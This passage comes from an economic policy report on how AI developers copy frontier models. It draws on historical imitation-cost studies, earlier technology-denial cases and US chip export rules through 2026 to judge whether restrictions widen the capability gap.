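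The copying follower also can't learn from a model before its release, so if the leader keeps each new model to itself for two months, the follower learns only from models that are at least two months old. Its steady gap behind the leader's finished models grows from 5 months to 7, while its gap behind released models eventually returns to 5.

The model has only one follower, but real followers also learn from one another. Suppose a third developer stays three months behind the leader and shares its work freely. If the copying follower loses all access to the leader but learns from the third developer at the same rate of 0.1, it settles five months behind that developer, and so eight months behind the leader. Without the third developer, its gap with the leader would grow indefinitely. A restriction on one follower therefore has much less effect if that follower can still learn from a developer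 close to the leader.

The model treats ability as a single dimension, but a follower may copy some abilities more easily than others, so a restriction can widen the gap in one field and barely change it in another. The lag in cybersecurity, for example, can differ from the lag on general tests, so a forecaster concerned with a particular danger should estimate h and c for the relevant ability. Followers may also have different goals. A company short of chips has good reason to make models cheaper to run, and an index of ability alone would not measure that progress.

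**No speed-up from AI research.** The leader's pace has been constant so far, but AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. With a changing pace, it helps to write the steady gap in months:

gap in months = (1 − h/g) / c.

Suppose AI doubles the pace of the leader's research. The outcome depends on whether the copying follower speeds up too:

| What doubles | Steady gap in months | Steady gap in units of ability |
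|---|---|---|
| Leader's progress only | 7.5 | 15 |
| Leader's progress and follower's own progress | 5 | 10 |
| Both of these, and the copying rate | 2.5 | 5 |

If AI doubles the speed of both developers' research, the lead in months stays the same but represents twice as much ability. If AI also makes copying faster, the lead in months halves. Chip restrictions could become more effective when AI speeds up research, because a developer needs compute to run large numbers of AI researchers, and a follower without it would be closer to the first row of the table. The formula gives only the level at which the gap would settle if the new pace held. If AI keeps accelerating research, the pace may change again before the gap settles.

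## What earlier technologies show about the cost and speed of copying

AI's own record is too short to give a reliable copying rate, but economists have measured copying in older industries for decades.

### What a copy costs

The economist Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first measurements of imitation cost in 1981. They studied 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies in the north-eastern United States. According to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, competitors had already copied 34 of the products. For the other 14, the company that invented the product estimated what a copy would take.

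On average, imitators spent 65 percent as much as the innovator and took 70 percent as long, but costs varied widely. For about half of the products, copying cost either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent as much as the original innovation. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing.

These costs cover everything from applied research to the factory and the marketing launch, and an imitator can't save much on a factory. Suppose the factory and launch made up 30 percent of the innovator's cost, and the imitator paid the same amount for them. The imitator's total would then be 65 percent of the innovator's if it spent half as much on research and development. A later survey, cited by Scherer, suggests that imitators usually save no more than that on research. In 86 percent of the industries surveyed, copying a major unpatented product cost more than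 half of what the first company had spent on research and development.

An AI follower can likewise skip many of the leader's failed experiments, but it still has to pay for a training run.

### What makes copying expensive or cheap

When copying cost as much as inventing, the reason was usually know-how that the innovator had gained from long experience with related products, had never written down, and had not disclosed in patents. Special equipment and complex engineering can also make copying as expensive as inventing. Scherer gives the example of a new airliner, which may take an imitator as much money and time as it took the first manufacturer.

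Companies estimated that a patent raised the cost of copying by a median of only 11 percent. The figure was about 30 percent for prescription drugs, but only 7 percent for electronics and machinery. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports that a patent added less than 20 percent to the cost for 23 of 33 products and at least doubled it for six. Competitors copied 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper, because the company would have had to disclose what it was keeping secret.

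Drugs depended most on patents because a rival chemist could often buy a new drug, quickly work out its composition, and start making it. AI models are harder to copy this way. A customer of a closed model sees only its answers. Someone who downloads an open model can study its design, but the weights don't contain a record of the training data or the failed experiments.

Publication also makes copying cheaper. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to trace how knowledge spread between American companies. The most common delay was 3.3 years for scientific findings and 4.8 years for technology. A citation shows that a company has built on an idea, which it may do long after first hearing of it, so these delays are a poor measure of how quickly news travels. The difference between them is more useful, and suggests that an AI leader can slow its followers by publishing less.

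A follower's own research helps it copy. Mansfield found that companies and countries that spend more on research in a field are quicker to take up other people's inventions in it. This finding suggests that a chip shortage could slow both a follower's own progress and its copying, which the simple model of catching up treats as separate. A follower that runs fewer experiments makes fewer discoveries and becomes worse at understanding and adapting the leader's.

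Being good at copying doesn't make a company good at original research. Mansfield's *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* found that Japanese companies developed new products faster and more cheaply than American ones, but apparently only when they built on technology from outside the company rather than technology they had developed themselves. A forecaster could check whether AI followers are also quick only with methods that others have already demonstrated.

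### How soon rivals start and how soon they arrive

An imitator that needs 70 percent of the innovator's time can still finish soon after the innovator, because it can start while the innovator is still working. In a study of 100 American companies, Mansfield reported in 1985 that rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Details of how a new product or process worked generally leaked within about a year.

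Together, these findings give a rough formula for the follower's lag. If the innovator needs *T* months, the imitator needs a fraction *r* of that time, and it starts *s* months after the innovator, then

lag = s + rT − T = s − (1 − r)T.

An imitator that needs 70 percent of the innovator's development time would take about 25 months to copy a product that took three years to develop. If it starts when the product goes on sale, its copy arrives 25 months later. If it learns of the project 15 months into development and starts at once, its copy arrives only 4 months after the original.

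If an AI leader needs 12 months to develop a model, a follower that copies at the average pace Mansfield found needs 8.4 months. To release its copy six months after the leader's release, the follower must have started 2.4 months before that release. A ban on using the released model can slow the follower's work after the release, but it doesn't affect the earlier work, which depends on leaks, published research and people who change jobs.

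Competitors have also been arriving sooner. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, studied 46 major product innovations in the United States. The time between a product's first sale and the arrival of later competitors fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. Agarwal and Gort attributed this mainly to the easier transfer of knowledge and skills between companies, and partly to growing markets.

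This trend supports the view that a lead is hard to keep when knowledge and skilled people move freely. But 3.4 years is the time until competition began, while the capability gap in AI measures the time until someone matches the leader. Matching the leader may have taken much longer, because a company can enter a market with a much worse product.

### From one country to another

The usual measure of how fast countries copy a technology is the adoption lag, the time between the technology's invention and its adoption in a particular country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated this lag for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The average lag was 45 years, and newer technologies spread faster than older ones.

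Records of when a country first used a technology are often missing, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of the curve showing how its use grew there. Use tends to grow fast at first and then more slowly. A country where growth is still slowing sharply therefore probably adopted the technology later than one where growth is already steady.

Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft found that adoption lags varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 years, nearly as large as the average. Differences between technologies explained 54 percent of the variation, and differences between countries only 18 percent. Forecasters should therefore be wary of applying an average lag to a new technology. Lags can also change within a country. They fell sharply in Japan as it developed rapidly before 1950, and in the East Asian "Tigers" as they did the same after 1950.

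In a smaller sample of 21 countries, Comin and Hobijn (2006) found that low education and a lack of openness to trade largely explained the lags where these factors mattered. This fits Abramovitz's view that latecomers need both skills and ways to acquire knowledge.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separated the date when a technology arrives from how much a country then uses it. They studied 25 technologies in 139 countries, from spinning machinery to the internet. The lags of Western and other countries converged, but the intensity of use diverged. Their trend lines give these approximate figures:

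| Year of invention | Typical lag, Western countries | Typical lag, other countries | Other countries' use, as a share of Western use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1980 | 11 years | 14 years | 25% |

Non-Western countries had nearly caught up with Western countries in how soon they adopted new technologies, but they used the newer ones only a quarter as much, after allowing for differences in income. Comin and Mestieri calculated that the narrowing gap in timing and the widening gap in use together account for about three quarters of the growth in the income gap between the two groups from 1820 to 2000. They did not try to explain why use diverged.

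AI could follow the same pattern if a chip shortage kept developers from serving many customers. Chip restrictions could then leave the capability gap unchanged but still limit how much AI the follower's economy uses. A forecaster who looks only at the best models would miss that effect.

In 2026, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the study to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and renewable energy. The average lag was still 41 years, but it was only 2 years for 4G mobile networks. Developing countries also appeared to use 4G 35 percent more intensively than advanced ones, but the data count everyone who lives within reach of a 4G network, whether or not they use it.

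The measured lag also depends on the starting date chosen. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a 1973 General Motors prototype and find an average lag of 37 years, but for most of that time there was no good mass-market electric car to adopt. AI has the same problem on a smaller scale, since a capability could be dated from a research paper, a finished model or a public release.

These studies can't be used to estimate a copying rate for AI. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) found that countries' use of a typical technology converged by about 4 percent a year. At that rate, a gap halves in 17 years, whereas Chinese developers have repeatedly matched American models in less than one. AI followers are also trying to build the technology, while most of the countries in these samples were only trying to use it.

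### What it cost to match an AI model

DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, allows a rough estimate of the cost of imitation in AI. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the final training run took 2.79 million hours of chip time, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same on many of DeepSeek's own tests, although it was clearly better at fixing real software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If it cost $30 million, DeepSeek's final run cost 19 percent as much.

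That percentage compares only the final runs. DeepSeek said in its report that its figure left out earlier research and experiments, and the figure also left out salaries and the cost of preparing data. The $2 rent is hypothetical, because DeepSeek owned its chips and had to pay for them even when they were idle or running a failed experiment. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips. Spread over four years, that is at least $125 million a year, or 22 times the published cost of the run. Only part of that spending was for V3, since the same chips trained other models and served customers.

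The cost of the leader's final training run also understates its total spending on a model. Epoch AI estimated that most of the computing power OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024 went to experiments and unreleased models. Anthropic has not published a comparable breakdown, but if it spent three dollars on experiments and failed runs for every dollar on the final run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost $120 million in compute.

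Some of DeepSeek's saving came from training its model later, whether or not it copied anything. Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. DeepSeek trained its model roughly eight months after Anthropic trained its own, and at that rate the cost would have fallen by a factor of about 2.5 in between. Anthropic could therefore have produced a model as good as its earlier one for about $48 million at the later date.

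The largest unknown is how much DeepSeek spent on experiments:

| DeepSeek's experiments, per dollar of final run | DeepSeek's total | Share of Anthropic's original cost | Share of Anthropic's cost eight months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $11 million | 9% | 23% |
| $3 | $22 million | 19% | 47% |
| $10 | $62 million | 51% | 128% |

DeepSeek's spending on chips makes the lowest total hard to believe. Matching the model probably cost between a fifth and a half of what the leader paid, less than Mansfield's average of 65 percent. This range depends as much on assumptions as on data. If Anthropic spent more on experiments than assumed here, the whole range should be lower. Amodei also runs a competitor of DeepSeek and supports export controls, so he had a reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement.

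The last column matters most for judging restrictions. If DeepSeek's total was near the top of the range, it saved money by waiting, and copying did not lower its costs below what Anthropic would have paid at the same date. A ban on access to the leader's models would not remove those savings as long as the follower could still get better training methods from publications or its own research.

Imitation cost also gives a rough test of whether a follower can keep up. If matching each new model costs 40 percent of what the leader paid, a follower with half the leader's budget can afford it, but one with a third cannot. Chip restrictions reduce what the follower's budget will buy, while restrictions on models and know-how raise the cost of imitation. Either kind may have little effect until the follower has no money to spare, so a forecaster needs to know how close the follower is to that point.

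### Where the comparison breaks down

The imitators Mansfield studied would have needed a factory even if they had stolen a blueprint. A follower that obtains an AI model's weights can copy them for almost nothing and needs chips only to run the model. Without the weights, it has to pay for a full training run. An average imitation cost for AI therefore combines two very different costs, and a single leak or publication of the weights can move a follower from the higher cost to the lower one.

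For a follower without the weights, the cost of imitation depends on how much of the leader's spending goes on the final training run. Suppose the follower avoids three quarters of the cost of experiments but pays the full cost of the run. If the run makes up a quarter of the leader's total, imitation costs 44 percent of the original. If it makes up 60 percent, imitation costs 70 percent. If spending on training runs grew faster than spending on experiments, copying would therefore save a smaller share of the cost, and a shortage of chips would become harder to offset by copying ideas.

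The companies Mansfield studied also copied products that could sell for years. An AI model that matches last year's leading model may earn little, because customers can already buy something better. Commercial AI followers may therefore have less reason to copy than companies copying a drug or a machine did. Low sales are not a problem for a government that wants a particular military or hacking capability, which may be just as useful to it a year late.

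## What happened when access was denied in the past

Except where patents applied, the imitators in those studies were mostly free to copy what they could. Governments have often tried to stop copying altogether, but few of these attempts left enough data for economists to estimate what would have happened without them.

The most convincing studies compare regions, factories, companies or scientists on the follower's side that lost more access with those that lost less. A war or an economic boom affects both groups, so the comparison largely cancels it out. But it also largely cancels out any effect of the restriction on the follower's whole country. For example, if the government responds by building up an entire industry, both groups may benefit. So none of these studies directly measures the gap between countries.

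### Britain's bans on emigration and machine exports

Britain led the world in mechanised textile production in the late eighteenth century, and Parliament tried to keep the machines and the people who understood them in the country. It had outlawed industrial espionage in 1719 and later banned the export of textile machinery. It let skilled workers emigrate from 1824 and lifted the machinery ban in 1843.

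In *Damming the Flood*, the historian Jeremy (1977) used the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated enforcement of these bans, to trace how they were enforced. He found that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time, despite the officials' ingenuity. For 19 years after 1824, for instance, a British mechanic could legally go abroad to build a machine that he could not legally ship there. Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blogger's notes on Jeremy's article.

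The book *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer* describes how France obtained both workers and machines throughout the eighteenth century. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2015) reports that the French government paid the wages of at least 100 foreign machine builders. A mill owner in Toulouse hired 12 engineers from Britain. Once they had built his mill, four of them took their knowledge to other companies, three to one in Aix and one to another in the Gironde.

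France still lagged. In 1790 it had about 900 spinning jennies, machines that spin many threads at once, while Britain had about 18,000. In 1806, French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn in London. Juhász thinks the bans were partly responsible. The French could get blueprints, but not enough people with the skill that comes only from working with the machines.

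Nobody has measured how much of the lag the bans caused. French spinners blamed British competition and petitioned for a ban on English cloth. Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* attributes the timing of the technology's arrival around Philadelphia to market forces, technical constraints, and efforts both to help and to hinder it. The British case does show that a follower can get around a restriction and still remain far behind.

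### French cotton behind the Napoleonic blockade

Napoleon unintentionally tested the spinners' complaint. War disrupted trade with Britain from 1803, and in late 1806, wanting to ruin British exporters, he closed the ports under his control to British goods. British yarn could then reach France only by long smuggling routes.

The blockade protected some regions much more than others. Ships could no longer sail straight to northern France, so goods bound there had to go through places such as Gibraltar, Malta or the Swedish port of Gothenburg. Routes to the south changed far less. Juhász measured the shortest route from London to each region of the French Empire, counting a kilometre by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land because shipping was much cheaper. The average distance rose from 379 kilometres to 1,055.

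She then compared how many mechanical spindles each region had in 1803 and in 1812. Regions whose distance from London rose more gained more spindles. The difference in spindles gained between a region at the 75th percentile of the increase in distance and one at the 25th was about as large as an average region's entire spinning capacity in 1812.

The effect lasted long after the blockade ended. Each extra spindle that a region gained from protection by 1812 led to about three extra spindles in 1840 and five or six in 1887. The machines wore out quickly, so the later spindles were not left over from the war. Protected regions also had higher industrial output per person into the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later, according to the published version of the paper (Juhász 2018).

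This case is mainly about protection from imports. British law kept machines and skilled workers from France both before and during the wars, but the price of the British yarn that French mills had to compete with changed. The case therefore supports one reason a restriction might backfire, which is that the follower's producers gain customers when the leader's product disappears from their market. A chip ban can have this effect too. It takes chips away from the companies that train models, but for the follower's chipmakers it also removes their strongest competitor.

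The evidence that France as a whole benefited is weaker than the evidence that some regions did. Some southern regions lost spindles, so part of the north's gain may have come at their expense. French cotton exports grew after the wars, even relative to British ones, which suggests the whole industry had improved. But France kept tariffs on British cotton after 1815, and the economic history blogger Pseudoerasmus (2016), in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, points out that the French industry was still strikingly backward in about 1860. He thinks continued protection must have been part of the reason. By then the French had been able to import British machines legally for 17 years, so Britain's bans can hardly still have been the main obstacle.

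Protection thus gave France a lasting cotton industry, but that industry did not catch up with Britain's. Juhász has warned against applying her result to the present. In *Testing the infant-industry argument* (American Economic Association, 2018), she notes that multinational companies now move technology and people around the world much more easily, so a follower may be able to reach the frontier much faster.

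### Scientists cut off from foreign research

In the First World War, scientists lost access to knowledge rather than machines. The war split them into an Allied camp, which included Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany. Afterwards, Allied scientists punished their German colleagues with a boycott that lasted until 1926.

In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) measured the loss of access partly from the stamps Harvard's librarians put on arriving journals. A leading German chemistry journal took 26 days to reach Harvard before World War I and about 500 days in 1917. The delay was still 100 days in the early 1920s and was almost back to normal by 1927. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918.

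Scientists' citations to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85 percent relative to their citations to research from home. They probably hadn't seen the new papers, since they kept citing the enemy's pre-war ones. If they had been refusing to cite enemies whose work they knew, they would have stopped citing those too.

Iaria and colleagues measured the effect of losing access by comparing scientists who had depended on research from the other camp with scientists who had not. American biochemists had depended on it, because Germany led the world in biochemistry. Before the war, research from the other camp made up 32 percent of their citations to frontier research, but only 6 percent of American biologists'. After 1914, the biochemists' output of papers in top journals fell by about a third relative to the biologists'. Italian physicists, who had relied even more on the other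 camp, published 55 percent less than they would have if they had depended only on research from home.

Iaria and colleagues tested whether the war itself could explain the result instead, since chemists worked on poison gas, for example, and some countries lost many more people than others. The result held when they left out the chemists, when they compared only scientists in the same field and camp, and when they allowed for each country's deaths and for fighting on its soil.

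Losing access to the top 1 percent of research reduced output at least twice as much as losing access to the top 3 percent. Iaria and colleagues identified the top papers by counting citations up to the present day, but a company deciding what to publish doesn't yet know which of its results will prove most important. A leader may therefore find it hard to slow its followers considerably by keeping only a few key results secret.

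The scientists who had relied on research from the enemy camp also produced less work worthy of a Nobel Prize nomination and introduced fewer of the new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. Losing access therefore damaged their original research, so restricting knowledge may slow a follower's own progress as well as its copying.

Their relative output had not recovered by 1930, four years after the boycott ended, even though journals were arriving on time again. That is too early to call the damage permanent, but restoring access did not undo it immediately.

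Both sides lost access, so this case is weak evidence of how restrictions affect the gap between them. A leader that stops exchanging research with a follower also stops learning from the follower's work, and it loses more when the follower produces more good research.

### The Soviet withdrawal from China

The Soviet Union's break with China provides the best evidence on whether equipment or know-how matters more. In the 1950s, the Soviets agreed to help China build huge industrial sites, a programme worth about 45 percent of China's national income in 1949. They were to send modern machinery and experts who would spend about three years training Chinese engineers and technicians. In July 1960, after a political quarrel, they suddenly withdrew the experts and stopped delivering machinery.

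In *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, Giorcelli and Li (2026) studied the programme's 304 steel plants. By the time of the withdrawal, 98 had received both equipment and training, 91 had received only equipment, and 115 had received neither and used old Chinese machinery.

This comparison is credible because accidents and delays largely decided which plants received Soviet equipment and training, and because all three groups of plants had been performing about equally well before the transfers. For example, plants in Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were supposed to be copies of the same Soviet plant, but a fire destroyed the furnace meant for Taiyuan. The experts arrived late, partly because their translators were slow to learn Chinese, and had time to train workers only in Baotou. A foreign specialist who visited in the early 1960s found high-quality steel in Baotou, while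 workers in Tangshan were copying Soviet designs without understanding them and scrapping much of what they made.

The advantage of modern equipment was modest and temporary, while the advantage of training kept growing:

| Years after the transfer | Extra output from equipment alone, compared with no transfer | Further extra output from training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No significant difference | 8% |
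| 7 | 12% | Between the figures for 2 and 20 years |
| 20 | No longer significant | 19% |
| 40 | Not significant | 49% |

After 40 years, the plants that got only the furnaces were producing about a third less steel than they would have with the training too.

Training had such a lasting effect because it taught engineers how to replace the equipment. By the late 1960s, new kinds of furnace had made the Soviet ones obsolete. Plants with trained engineers developed a more modern steelmaking process themselves and installed the new furnaces, but plants that had received only equipment were no more likely to do so than plants that had received nothing. The trained engineers did this while China was almost closed to foreign technology, since the West also maintained an embargo until at least 1978.

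The Soviet withdrawal ended the supply of machinery, but the 98 trained plants could already manage without it. A leader considering a similar cut-off should therefore ask how much its follower has already learned.

The study has two important limits. No plant received training without modern equipment, so the results only show what know-how adds to good equipment. The plants were also state-owned, with output targets and no risk of closure. A private company that fell this far behind might have gone bankrupt or hired the engineers it lacked.

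### Export controls on China since 2007

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. Economists have found it hard to measure what these restrictions achieved, but one famous breach shows how they can fail when companies in allied countries violate them. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts how Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviets advanced milling machines. The machines helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers.

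The best study of how companies respond to export controls concerns a later American rule. In June 2007, the US government began requiring licences for certain exports to China that had civilian uses but might go to the military. A draft of the rule had covered 77 product categories, but officials removed 18 after a review, which gave researchers a natural comparison group.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese companies that had imported the controlled products with companies that had imported only the removed ones. The rule cut imports of the controlled products from the United States by 90 percent of their earlier average. Imports from all foreign countries together fell by 55 percent, so other countries did not make up for the lost American imports.

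The affected companies responded with more research:

| Measure, up to 2013 | Change relative to the comparison companies |
|---|---|
| Spending on research and development | +49% |
| Patent applications | +41% |
| Patent applications related to the controlled products | +65% |
| Active inventors | +30% |

The increase began soon after the rule and grew over time. The Chinese suppliers of the controlled products responded even more strongly. Their patent applications related to those products more than quadrupled, while their other applications did not increase significantly. They were in much the same position as the French spinners, with a foreign competitor suddenly gone from their market.

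Officials tended to keep products on the list that were more useful to the military and harder to buy elsewhere, so the removed products were not a random selection. If China's government was already investing heavily in military technology, companies that used the products still on the list might have done more research anyway. But the increase in research was concentrated among companies that the state did not own, which makes this explanation less likely.

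A bigger problem is that research spending and patents are not the same as capability. The companies also lost products they had wanted, and the study does not show whether their technology ended up better or worse than it would have been with access. The same increase in spending could narrow the gap or leave it wider, depending on how much progress it produces. Suppose the copying follower in the simple model, whose gap grew from 5 months to 7.1 after the cut in its copying rate, responds by spending 49 percent more on research. If its own progress also rises by 49 percent, the gap shrinks to 3.6 months. If progress rises only with the square root of spending, by 22 percent, the gap settles at 5.6 months, still wider than the original 5.

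Companies also look for new suppliers. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, studied the Chinese companies on the US government's export control lists, which in most cases prevent American companies from selling them certain technology. The listed companies formed new links with Chinese suppliers, and their existing suppliers from other countries earned more revenue. The Dutch company ASML, for example, sold them more chipmaking machines until the Dutch government restricted its exports several years later under American pressure.

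### What restrictions cost the leader

Crosignani and colleagues mainly studied the American suppliers. When the government put one of their Chinese customers on an export control list, the suppliers' share prices fell 2.5 percent more than market movements would explain. The suppliers lost an average of $857 million each in market value, or $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profits and employment also fell.

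Part of the damage came about because suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably for fear that these customers would pass the technology on. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not replace the lost business with new customers in America or in friendly countries.

There is little evidence that these losses slowed American research enough to affect the capability gap. The suppliers did not cut capital investment significantly, and Crosignani and colleagues suggest that their long-term opportunities had changed little. A 2.5 percent fall in share prices is not evidence of a loss of pace close to the 23 percent that would have cancelled out the restriction in the simple model.

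CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, a reply to one of the paper's authors, accepts that controls cost American companies sales but argues that their position relative to competitors matters more. It sees the main danger as foreign companies taking over the market and helping China reach the frontier. The finding that suppliers from other countries gained revenue suggests that this danger is real, and that a leader acting alone can lose sales without denying the follower much.

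American satellites are the standard example. In 1999, Congress moved commercial communications satellites onto the list of munitions, which made them and their parts much harder to export. European manufacturers responded by advertising satellites without controlled American parts, and China launched some of them. The United States moved most commercial satellites back to the ordinary export list in 2014. American manufacturers lost market share in between, but it is unclear how much of the loss the rules caused, because demand for satellites also slumped after the telecoms boom of the late 1990s and European competitors were already improving.

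American machine tool makers were already losing customers to Japanese rivals at home, where export controls made no difference, before the controls were tightened after the Soviet propeller affair. This is a reason for caution about the claim in CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures* that the stricter controls drove those companies out of business.

These costs probably affect more companies than they used to. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024.

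### When denial worked

| Case | What the follower lost | Was there a substitute? | Did its producers have a protected home market? | Effect on the follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British bans, until 1824 and 1843 | People and equipment | Yes, smuggled machines and recruited workers | Not in France before 1803 | Slow adoption, but nobody knows how much the bans contributed |
| Napoleonic blockade, 1803–13 | Imports of finished goods | Yes, French yarn | Yes | More spinning in protected regions, until at least 1887 |
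| Split in science, 1914–26 | Knowledge | Very little in fields that the other camp led | Not relevant | About a third fewer papers from US biochemists, with no recovery by 1930 |
| Soviet withdrawal: plants that missed only the training | People and know-how | No | Yes | About a third less steel after 40 years |
| Soviet withdrawal: plants that missed the equipment as well | People, know-how and equipment | Only old Chinese machinery | Yes | The further loss from missing the equipment faded within 20 years |
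| US rule on exports to China, 2007 | Equipment | Partly, from Chinese suppliers | Partly | More research and patents, but unknown effect on capability |
| US export control lists | Equipment and technology | Yes, from Chinese and other foreign suppliers | Partly | New suppliers, but unknown effect on capability |

Denying access did the most lasting damage when followers lost knowledge or training they could not get elsewhere. Losing equipment did less harm, or did harm for a shorter time, and companies that already had capable researchers responded by doing more research.

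A protected home market helped the French spinners and probably the Chinese suppliers, but it was not enough without know-how. All 304 Chinese steel plants had guaranteed buyers, yet output stayed almost flat at those that received nothing from the Soviets. Critics who expect a restriction to create a strong domestic industry therefore need to show that the follower has know-how as well as customers.

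Only four studies with a good comparison group support this pattern, and only one of them, on the Soviet withdrawal, separates equipment from know-how while holding other conditions the same. In the others, several things differ at once. For example, the science case involved both a loss of knowledge and a lack of substitutes, so it can't show which mattered more. The sample may also understate how well restrictions can work, because if a leader completely cut off an entire country, economists would have no less affected group to compare.

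Substitutes may be easier to find today. CNAS (2020), an American think tank, observed that research is spread more evenly across countries than it was 20 years earlier, which gives a follower more places to look. But an AI follower may find it harder to recover from the loss of equipment than the steel plants did. A plant can run the same furnace for decades, whereas a developer needs more computing power for each new generation of models to keep up with the frontier.

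## Denying chips and rented computing power

Chip restrictions can slow an AI developer even if it keeps every chip it already has. The United States first restricted chips sent to China, then gradually extended the restrictions to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### The rules since 2022

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US government bans exports to China of AI chips as powerful as Nvidia's A100 or better |
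| October 2023 | Tighter limits catch the weakened chips that Nvidia had designed to satisfy the first rule, and sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries now need a licence |
| January to May 2025 | The Biden administration publishes a worldwide licensing system, and the Trump administration announces that it will not enforce it |
| April to December 2025 | Washington stops sales of the H20, allows them again, and then announces that it will allow the much stronger H200 |
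| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review replaces presumed refusal for chips of the H200's class |
| 31 May 2026 | Official guidance confirms that the 2023 rule on foreign subsidiaries still applies |
| 19 November 2026 | Large amounts of rented compute for Chinese companies need a licence anywhere in the world |

The January 2026 rule allows some chip shipments to China and Macau, with limits. Total shipments of a chip there can't exceed half of what American customers have received, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

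A sale also needs Beijing's consent, and Beijing has blocked purchases of the H200. It had earlier refused imports of the weaker H20. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Council on Foreign Relations analysis that projected a growing American lead in chips, McGuire considered that refusal almost certainly a negotiating tactic. Beijing may also want to keep customers for Huawei. In either case, part of China's chip shortage is now the Chinese government's choice, and a forecaster shouldn't attribute that part to American rules.

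The November rule applies when a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined speed. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*). Morrison Foerster notes that several data centres count as one if they are networked to work as a unit.

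Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), data centres that already served Chinese companies above this level have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The Bureau will decide case by case, so the rule may not amount to a ban. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer is American. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

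### How a shortage slows a follower

A company with fewer chips has to train smaller models, train them on less data, or wait longer for each one. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Chen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that Moonshot planned to make K3's successor, K4, much larger and was looking for more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200.

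Researchers also have to try fewer ideas or rely on smaller experiments, which are a worse guide to what will happen at full scale.

An AI developer's customers compete with its researchers for chips. Three days after launching K3, Moonshot had stopped accepting new subscribers because it could not meet demand, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). A company can protect its research for a while by turning customers away, but it gives up revenue that could have paid for more research.

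A developer short of chips can also serve its customers on another company's chips. In August, Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about running K3 on their cloud platforms in return for up to 30 percent of the revenue, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). This arrangement would free Moonshot's own chips for training. Chip restrictions can therefore limit a follower's training more than its sales, or the reverse, depending on who will host its models.

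### How much progress comes from compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. They collected the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. If *y* is the share of questions a model answers correctly, adjusted for guessing, their equation is

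ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder.

The period term captures methods that the whole field shares. The developer term captures what one company does better than others with the same compute, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder covers what is specific to a single model.

Compute accounted for most of the progress at the frontier. The best model in the first year of the data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30 percent, and the best in the last nine months, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85 percent. The left side of the equation rose by 2.5 between them:

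| Source of the change | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 |
| Developer-specific methods | +0.3 |
| Peculiarities of the two models | −1.3 |

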